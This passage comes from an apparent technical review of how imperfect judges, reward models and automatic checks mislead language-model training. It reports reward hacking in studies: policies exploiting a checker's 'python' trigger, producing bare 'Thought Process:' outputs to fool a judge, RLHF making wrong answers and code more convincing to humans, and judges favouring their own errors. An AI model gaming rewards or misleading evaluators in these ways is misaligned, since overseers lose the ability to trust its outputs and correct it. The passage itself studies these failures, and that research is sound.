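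Systematic errors can do far more damage than random ones at the same error rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic tasks with a deliberately faulty checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, one version rewarded any wrong answer that contained the word "python", and the model's success rate ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model would rarely have used the word at first, but each time it did, it was rewarded and became more likely to use the word again. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, the success rate stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

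A judge's error rate before training therefore poorly predicts the results of training, because the policy may learn to produce exactly the answers that fool the judge. Ordinary model judges have the same weakness. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, a model judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and after training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

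Collecting more labels does not help here. If hurried judges favour a tidy layout, more of their comparisons only give the policy a clearer signal to produce tidy answers.

### Why a panel of models adds so little

Developers often ask several models to judge an answer and take a vote, which corrects an error only if most of the judges do not share it. A standard formula converts a panel of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

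$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. The panel counts as $n$ judges when $\rho$ is 0 and as one judge when $\rho$ is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of $\rho = 0.39$, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise the effective number of independent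 judges above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. People were more independent by the same measure, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets.

Newer models are more accurate, but the mistakes they still make overlap heavily. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two replies was better. On RewardBench, a standard test for judges, they were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a set of comparisons about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, which was below their average accuracy of 71%.

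Adding weaker judges makes a panel more independent, but does not always make it more accurate. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and open models had an effective size of 3.8, yet its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench comparisons, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to show judges making mostly different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked the work of research and coding agents against lists of requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research and 20.6% for coding. But low overlap doesn't rule out correlated errors. If two independent judges each err on 20% of items, about 11% of the items that either gets wrong will be errors for both, so an overlap of 16% could still reflect some correlation. The result suggests that judges have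 more varied weaknesses when they check long work against specific requirements than when they compare short replies.

A model that judges its own work during training will also tend to reward the mistakes it already makes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own and one another's wrong answers. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after a correction for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were.

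### The same judge on an easy and a hard task

Even a judge whose error rates never change gives less reliable approvals as tasks get harder. Take the same judge as before, who accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers are correct, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an accepted answer is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

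The table applies this to 1,000 answers on an easy task, where 80% are correct, and 1,000 on a hard one, where 5% are.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 950 |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 720 | 45 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 40 | 190 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 720/760, about 95% | 45/235, about 19% |

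The judge is as good at assessing answers on the hard task as on the easy one, but it sees many more wrong answers there, so it approves more of them. To keep 95% of accepted answers correct on the hard task, the judge could approve only about one in every 400 wrong answers.

How much this matters depends on how developers use the approvals. If they fine-tune the policy on accepted answers, four out of five demonstrations on the hard task are wrong. Reinforcement learning is less affected, since $J$ is still 0.7 and correct answers still earn more reward on average. But at a success rate of 5%, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, so any reward in those groups is a mistake. Random mistakes cancel out over many groups, but systematic ones keep moving the policy in the same direction, and there are few correct answers to counteract them.

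### How error rates change with the problem and the policy

Real judges' error rates vary. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions and then judge one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 4,444 questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts, and all had known answers that the judges did not see. Each model attempted every question 64 times, and they measured a question's difficulty by the average success rate across models.

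Judges recognised correct answers less often on harder problems. According to figures Gupta and Joshi cite, the judge rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers that judges caught showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Judges seem to reject correct answers because they often solve the problem themselves and compare results. If their own solution is wrong, a correct answer looks like a mistake. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had another model read GPT-4o's explanations. It found an error in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

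This method can even make a judge worse than chance. If a question has three options and the judge always settles on a wrong one, it will reject every correct answer and accept about half of the wrong ones, because they match its own mistake. Its average accuracy on correct and wrong answers is then 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. On the hardest text-reasoning questions, the judges did score below 50%.

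False approvals depended more on which model wrote the answer. To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Weak models often contradict themselves or get simple arithmetic wrong. Stronger models are more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so no single line looks wrong.

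Because the judge caught only 17% of errors, its $J$ cannot exceed 0.17, even if it accepted every correct answer. If half of Qwen3-32B's answers were correct, at most 55% of the answers the judge accepted would be correct, compared with 50% if it accepted everything.

A more capable judge helps on problems of medium difficulty, where judging ability rose steadily with problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, judging ability levelled off at an average accuracy of about 65%, equivalent to a $J$ of 0.3. That would be enough for slow progress if the errors were random, but consistent, mistaken reasoning is unlikely to produce random errors. Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, even though these judges had reference answers. Training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

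Models that reason at length before giving a verdict have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues repeated their tests with the reasoning versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Both still recognised fewer correct answers on hard problems and caught fewer errors by strong generators, although the second decline was milder. Unlike the other judges, they also caught fewer wrong answers as problems got harder. On computer-use tasks, *OSReward* found that explicit reasoning raised the accuracy of the weakest judge by 2.8 percentage points and that of the strongest by only 0.4.

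These results suggest that a judge may become less reliable simply because training has improved the policy. This is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues compared separate models rather than following one policy through training.

### How well human experts agree

Developers might hope to rely on human experts to judge long research tasks. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, asked three experts to judge complete social science studies that AI agents had carried out. Using a fixed rubric, the experts assessed whether the data could answer the question, whether the method could support a causal claim, and whether the reported results matched the calculations.

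They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.67. If chance alone produced agreement half the time, two experts would have agreed on about 84% of verdicts. That is fairly good for such long work, but many of the studies had glaring faults. Without human checkpoints, 72% of the AI runs had at least one critical failure, such as a question that relied on variables missing from the data.

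Agreement was much lower when experts had to grade overall quality. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, had two experts rate 21 AI-written analyses on a seven-point scale. The AI's task was to predict from gene activity which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. The intraclass correlation between the experts' ratings was -0.15, where 1 means perfect agreement and around 0 means the raters do not favor the same outputs. The experts' scores differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two methods being compared.

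The sample is tiny, and a gap of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale is not large. The correlation was low partly because the analyses were of similar quality. But preference training often depends on this kind of comparison, between two decent answers from the same policy. Experts who agree that a study is unusable may still provide little information about which of two plausible studies is better.

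High agreement does not guarantee accuracy either, since people can share mistakes just as models do. In a study by Wen and colleagues, people's verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the programs' true correctness. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two people's verdicts would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The programs must therefore have had features that misled several people in the same way.

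### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

A policy can also learn to make its judge's task harder, because any answer that persuades the judge earns a reward. Wen and colleagues tried to measure this effect with human judges. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers that the judges did not have.

The first task used QuALITY, a reading test in which groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. One run used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another used one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies.

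The second task was to write programs for problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges with about 34 tests each. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Judges were paid more for correct verdicts.

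| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in points | Judges' error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after RLHF, although the share of correct ones barely changed. The rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. Both figures cover only questions that the model got wrong before and after RLHF, so the rise reflects more convincing wrong answers rather than a greater number of them.

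The judges put slightly more effort into checking programs written after RLHF, spending 558 seconds compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests. Their comments suggest that before RLHF, the reading model's answers sometimes supported one option and then the other, or included made-up evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its answers kept to one side and the made-up evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed every test that the judge tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clearer structure made the fault easy to find.

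As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. This time accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less. So the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seem to have caused most of the effect.

### A failed replication

The study became a common example of how ordinary preference training misleads people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to build on it. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that when they reran the reading experiment, the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Looking for the cause in the code, they found that neither the policy nor the reward model had the text it needed.

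The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and for 86% to 88% of the stories it answered no. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so it could not check whether an argument was true and could only score how plausible it sounded. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper does not discuss the missing story.

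They then fixed the version with the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, and had the policy write its argument before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is roughly the level of guessing.

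The new base model could have explained part of this improvement, so Chandna and colleagues kept that model and removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that most of the gain came from access to the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the slight fall in the original experiment must have depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

Their limited computing budget covered only this one version. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the task-specific reward model, which had also lacked the story. In the programming experiment, the code cut off the problem description in 30% to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this accounts for most of the programming result.

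The original authors replied that they had left out the story on purpose. They argued that people with limited time cannot check a long text, and that earlier studies of AI debate had also kept the text from judges. They added that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts and that common training software also shortens them. They still describe the effect as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

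The comparison with hurried people is not very convincing, because a reward model with no text is a much weaker judge than the people in these studies. The human judges in the paper's own study had the whole passage for three minutes, and those in the earlier debate studies had other help, such as quotations that a program had checked against the text. Shortened inputs may well be common, but a developer who noticed that they made most questions unanswerable would treat the shortening as a bug.

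The finding that human judges approved more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. But the reading experiments show what happens when a reward cannot depend on the truth, and we can infer little from them about how often preference training misleads people when the reward model has the relevant evidence. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. The programming result is better evidence for the original claim, because a program that passes two easy tests is more likely to be correct, but nobody has repeated the experiment with complete problem descriptions.

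The replication also leaves open whether better training makes the remaining errors more convincing. The repaired policy still got 28% of the questions wrong, and Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge those answers. The comparison of weak and strong generators suggests that a policy's mistakes can become harder to notice as it becomes more accurate.

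## Reward models on answers unlike those they were trained on

Even if judges label every comparison correctly, a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output a number, from generative ones, which write a critique. Both kinds can accurately evaluate answers like those they were trained on but misjudge unfamiliar ones, and hard tasks produce many unfamiliar answers.

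### What a good fit leaves open

For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the training loss of the Bradley–Terry model is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}\right)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. It shrinks as the chosen answer's lead in score grows, whatever feature of the answers produces that lead.

Suppose a simple reward model computes the score $r = a \cdot \text{correct} + b \cdot \text{long}$, where each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. Suppose that in every easy comparison, the chosen answer is correct and long, while the rejected one is wrong and short. The difference in score is then always $a+b$, so the comparisons don't determine how much of it should come from each feature. The table gives three models with the same loss. The last column is for a hard problem where the correct answer is short and the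 wrong one is long.

| Weight on correctness, $a$ | Weight on length, $b$ | Loss on easy comparisons | Predicted chance that a judge prefers the correct answer to the hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 5% |

If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and produces a model like the one in the middle row. More easy comparisons of the same kind would not change this. A confident tone or a tidy layout can mislead a reward model in the same way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a stranger case, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

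A reward model may have to score unfamiliar answers because the tasks have become harder, so that good answers look different from those in the comparisons it was trained on. Even on the same tasks, training can change the policy so that it writes answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons. Developers can test for the first problem before training the policy if they have some labelled hard tasks. The second is harder to predict because the reward model's own scores determine how the policy changes. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good results after training.

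### Labels for the steps of harder problems

Scoring each step separately may help with harder tasks, since a single step can be easier to judge than a whole solution. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on easy competition problems, partly with step labels, and the models helped to choose among answers to harder ones. How well step scoring works depends heavily on how developers obtain the labels.

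One way to label the steps in a solution is to pay people to do it, as the creators of the PRM800K dataset did. This is expensive, so many developers instead sample continuations. They take a problem with a known answer, cut a solution off after a given step, and have a model finish it several times. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports doing this for solutions to about 500,000 problems, with eight continuations per step. The version that worked best labelled a step correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

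This label measures whether the model can still reach the answer, which is different from whether the step is right. If each continuation succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that the step gets a "correct" label is

$$1-(1-q)^8$$

Suppose a solution to John's bill begins by counting only 30 miles a day. The step is wrong, but if 30% of continuations add the missing journey home, at least one of eight will do so 94% of the time, and the step will be labeled "correct". The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If a step is right but only 5% of continuations solve the problem, all eight fail 66% of the time and the step is labeled "wrong". On an easy problem where 80% of continuations succeed, this would happen about three times in a million. Sampled labels can therefore become less reliable as problems get harder, even if the method stays the same.

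Zhang and colleagues compared sampled labels with labels from a model judge and from people. They had a 7-billion-parameter policy write eight answers to each problem in seven mathematics and science benchmarks, then used each reward model to choose one of the eight.

| Method of choosing among eight answers | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, with no reward model | 66.2 |
| Reward model with sampled labels | 65.9 |
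| Reward model with labels from a model judge | 65.3 |
| Reward model with human labels | 64.9 |
| Final 7-billion-parameter reward model | 67.6 |
| Final 72-billion-parameter reward model | 69.3 |
| Perfect choice, if any of the eight is correct | 74.7 |

None of the first three reward models did better than a simple vote, and the one trained on human labels did worst. But on a separate test of finding the first faulty step, training on human labels gave a score of 44.3 on olympiad-level problems, compared with 19.8 for sampled labels. Sampled labels did better only on grade-school problems, by 74.0 to 68.2. The human labels covered only MATH problems and far fewer solutions, yet they transferred to harder problems better than the larger set of automatically sampled labels.

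The two tests give conflicting results because best-of-eight accuracy counts only the final answer. The policy sometimes reached the right answer through faulty steps, and Zhang and colleagues found that this happened more often on harder problems. A reward model that detects the faulty steps may reject such an answer and score lower as a result. Several existing step-scoring models had shifted towards judging the final answer, giving their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of the chosen solutions.

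For their final models, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the sampled continuations and a model judge agreed on where the first error was. In a trial, this filter removed about 60% of the data, yet the reward model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The final 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points over majority voting, while picking a correct answer whenever one was available would have gained 8.5. On OlympiadBench, the hardest competition set of the seven, it gained 3.2 points out of a possible 15.2.

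A newer method allows for the possibility that a later step repairs an error. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained a model to estimate two probabilities for each step $t$: the chance $\alpha_t$ that it breaks valid reasoning, and the chance $\beta_t$ that it repairs invalid reasoning. The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is valid after the step is

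$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If the first step has a 90% chance of introducing an error, $p_1$ is 0.1. If the second has an 80% chance of repairing it and no chance of introducing another, $p_2$ rises to 0.82. The final value depends on every earlier step, so a label for the whole solution also provides information about the steps. Gan and colleagues used these cheaper whole-solution labels together with a fifth of the human labels in PRM800K. Their method improved results over Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 5.6% when it guided a search through partial solutions and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. They built on a newer language model, which may account for part of the gain.

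### Benchmarks of harder and longer work

The step-scoring models also did much worse on proofs by stronger policies. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4's solutions to recent olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 37.3 at finding the first error, against 78.3 on the older benchmark ProcessBench. When it judged every step separately, its scores imply that it accepted about 90% of correct steps but caught only about 22% of wrong ones. The resulting $J$ is 0.12, a very weak training signal.

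Harder problems are only one possible cause of this drop. The solutions came from stronger models, most of the questions were open-ended, and the mathematicians also counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. The result therefore shows the combined effect of several changes, as would happen if a developer used an old reward model to train a frontier policy.

Changes in format can also exaggerate a drop in scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. But the new benchmark offers four answers instead of two. A reward model that ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. This alone could account for most of the drop. Comparing subjects within the new benchmark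 is more informative. The top model chose correctly 98.4% of the time when the wrong answers were off-topic, but only 66.3% of the time when it had to check whether an answer followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

Step-scoring models also detect some kinds of error better than others. For *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert different kinds of error into correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.4 on solutions in which an attempted correction introduced a new mistake, but 51.6 on solutions that divided the problem into redundant parts.

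Reward models can also fail when they judge answers about long texts. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four generative reward models on pairs of such answers. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, the best model was almost always right about single documents. At 4,000 tokens, all four were right less than half the time. With long inputs they often failed to give a verdict in the required format, so these results don't mean that they had learned to prefer worse answers. Training on long texts raised the average score of one 8-billion-parameter model from 31.3 to 43.9 over a wider set of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9, and random guessing would have scored 37.5.

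Records of agents at work show the same pattern. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that judges were 4 to 13 points less accurate on individual steps, and 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error, in the longest quarter of these records. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Agents via Planning* that scalar reward models, generative reward models and general language models used as judges all did sharply worse on long tasks. Training on longer examples may not help all of these models. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), such training tended to make generative reward models more accurate on long answers but made little difference to scalar ones.

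*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) compares training a policy with a reward model's preferences on the hardest quarter of a set of prompts with training it on an equal number of easier ones. Training on the hard prompts raised one model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat replies, from 18.1 to 24.2, while training on the easier ones raised it to 29.5. But prompts counted as hard when the same reward model gave the policy's answers low scores on average, so the experiment cannot separate prompts that were difficult for the policy from prompts whose answers the reward model misjudged.

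### A policy that moves away from its training data

Even if the tasks never change, the policy does. When training maximises the reward model's score $\hat r$ with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, \hat r(x,y)}$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this change an exponential tilting of the original distribution. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, and that the reward model scores it 10 points above the others. With $\eta = 1$, this kind of answer would make up about 69% of the new policy's outputs. A set of a few thousand comparisons might not contain a single example of it, so the high score could be little more than a guess.

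Best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, can have the same effect without changing the policy. Suppose 49.5% of a policy's answers are good, 49.5% are bad and 1% are worthless but full of confident padding. The reward model correctly scores good answers 1 and bad ones 0, but it wasn't trained on padded answers and scores them 2.

| Number of answers, $n$ | Chance that a padded answer wins | Average reward-model score | Share of chosen answers that are good |
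|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.52 | 50% |
| 6 | 6% | 1.04 | 93% |
| 64 | 47% | 1.47 | 53% |
| 256 | 92% | 1.92 | 8% |

Selecting the highest-scoring answer helps a great deal when there are six to choose from, but with 256 it almost always picks one that the reward model overrates. The reward model's score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who watched only that score would see nothing wrong. The reward model would also look 99% accurate on a random sample of single answers.

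Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure it in detail for language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a small model's score, the proxy reward, and recorded how the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward, changed.

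The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues described this with two curves, one for best-of-$n$ and one for reinforcement learning (RL):

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly they turn into losses. Both coefficients depend on the method, the reward model and its data.

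The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would be at $d=2$, or about 148 answers, with a true reward of 1.00. The true reward would fall to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and that form then correctly predicted their results for up to 60,000.

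Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. Ordinary noise does not explain the fall, because if the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, the true reward would still rise half as much as the proxy.

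Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalizing divergence only acted like stopping training early and did not produce a higher true reward at any given distance, though this may depend on the training settings. The experiment also measured only the difference between two reward models. If people and the large reward model both prefer a convincing wrong answer, that answer counts as good in the experiment.

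### How far a given set of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward. They proved that the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

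$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, allowing the policy to move further cannot raise this limit.

They then repeated the older experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy, though the square root fit the larger proxies better. A straight line explained only 57.1%, so returns diminish very quickly. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going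 from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

The result also suggests how hard to optimise. The divergence of best-of-$n$ is close to $\log n - 1$, so a developer with twice as many comparisons can safely choose among roughly twice as many answers. However, the experiments used new prompts from the same general collection, not harder ones. In the formula, harder tasks might correspond to a smaller $p$, because fewer of the labelled answers would resemble good answers to them. With 100,000 comparisons and no limit on divergence, the maximum gain is $3.9\sigma$ if $p$ is 1% and $1.5\sigma$ if $p$ is 0.001%. This extrapolates from a simple model, but it shows how the two kinds of shift can add up. On harder tasks, it may take less optimisation for a reward model to become misleading.

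A high benchmark score does not remove this risk. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark predicted best-of-$n$ results well, but that reinforcement learning could work much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

### How much the remedies help

The most direct remedy is to have judges compare some of the policy's new answers during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with fresh labels for each, the final true reward rises by

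$$\beta d \log k$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 4$, four rounds would add 1.39 standard deviations of the true reward, and eight would add 2.08. Each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. They did find that training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times changed nothing.

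Fresh labels still contain the judges' systematic errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a different way to update the reward model, by giving it access to the policy's changing internal activations. In a case study, these activations differed clearly between normal and overoptimised answers. This difference could help detect overoptimisation early, but activations alone do not indicate which answers people would prefer.

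Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by using the lowest. This helps when the models score an unfamiliar answer differently. *PIRA* (2025) describes the resulting robustness as partial, and it cites a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The example of correct and long answers shows a likely reason. Training on those comparisons pushes every reward model toward rewarding length, so all of them could give the wrong answer the higher score. Panels of language-model judges have the same weakness.

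Reward models that reason before giving a score have brought larger gains, at least in mathematics. On Pandit and colleagues' olympiad proofs, GPT-5 scored 85.8 at judging individual steps and the much smaller reasoning model gpt-oss-20B scored 70.9, while the best step-scoring reward model scored 60.3. Llama-3.3-70B, which writes out a verdict but does not reason at length, scored only 18.4. The reasoning models were also newer and better at mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *AgentProcessBench* offers a closer comparison because it tests Gemini both with and without explicit reasoning. On long agent tasks, Gemini's accuracy dropped substantially without reasoning but stayed fairly stable with it. On computer-use tasks, however, *OSReward* found that reasoning improved results by less than three points.

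A written explanation also lets us check whether a reward model is right for the right reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that 19 language models gave for their preferences with those of human experts. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the better reply, but o3 checked the advertisements' length, while o3-mini relied on a claim in the reply's heading that they were under 100 characters. The two models were about equally accurate overall, yet o3-mini gave the experts' reasons only about half as often. A policy could easily exploit a reward model that relies on such headings.

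Wang and colleagues then trained generative reward models with a reward that multiplied two scores, one for the correct verdict and one for matching the experts' reasons. A correct verdict with none of the right reasons earned nothing. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this raised accuracy by 3 points on one benchmark and 7 on another, and raised the share of the experts' reasons that the reward model gave from 25% to 37%. Training a policy with the new reward model improved the policy's creative writing results by 7%.

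This is some of the best evidence that a richer signal can make a reward model depend less on superficial features. But the method needs experts who can explain correctly why one answer is better, and when a task is hard to judge, their explanations may be as unreliable as their verdicts.

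## Automatic checks that cover only part of the task

An automatic check applies the same rule to every answer, so a confident tone or a tidy layout doesn't affect the score. That makes it more dependable than a human judge or a reward model, but only for the properties it covers. It may cover nearly everything that makes an answer good on a small task, but it usually covers a much smaller share on a large one.

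### From one function to a feature

The developers of stdlib-js, an open-source collection of JavaScript functions, wanted a function that extracts part of a text by counting visible characters. JavaScript stores some emoji, such as a family of four, as several units, so its built-in function can cut an emoji in half. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave this job to an AI agent in a study described in its *Research Update* (2025).

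The developers had written 26 tests for ten kinds of input, including empty texts, negative positions and emoji with different skin tones. These tests cover most of what matters, because people who use the function mainly want correct output. But the agent's version contains code that never runs. It counts the breaks between characters, adds one to get the number of characters, and later handles the case where that number is zero, which is impossible. No test of the function's output could reveal this mistake. It doesn't harm users, but a later developer has to work out why the extra code is there.

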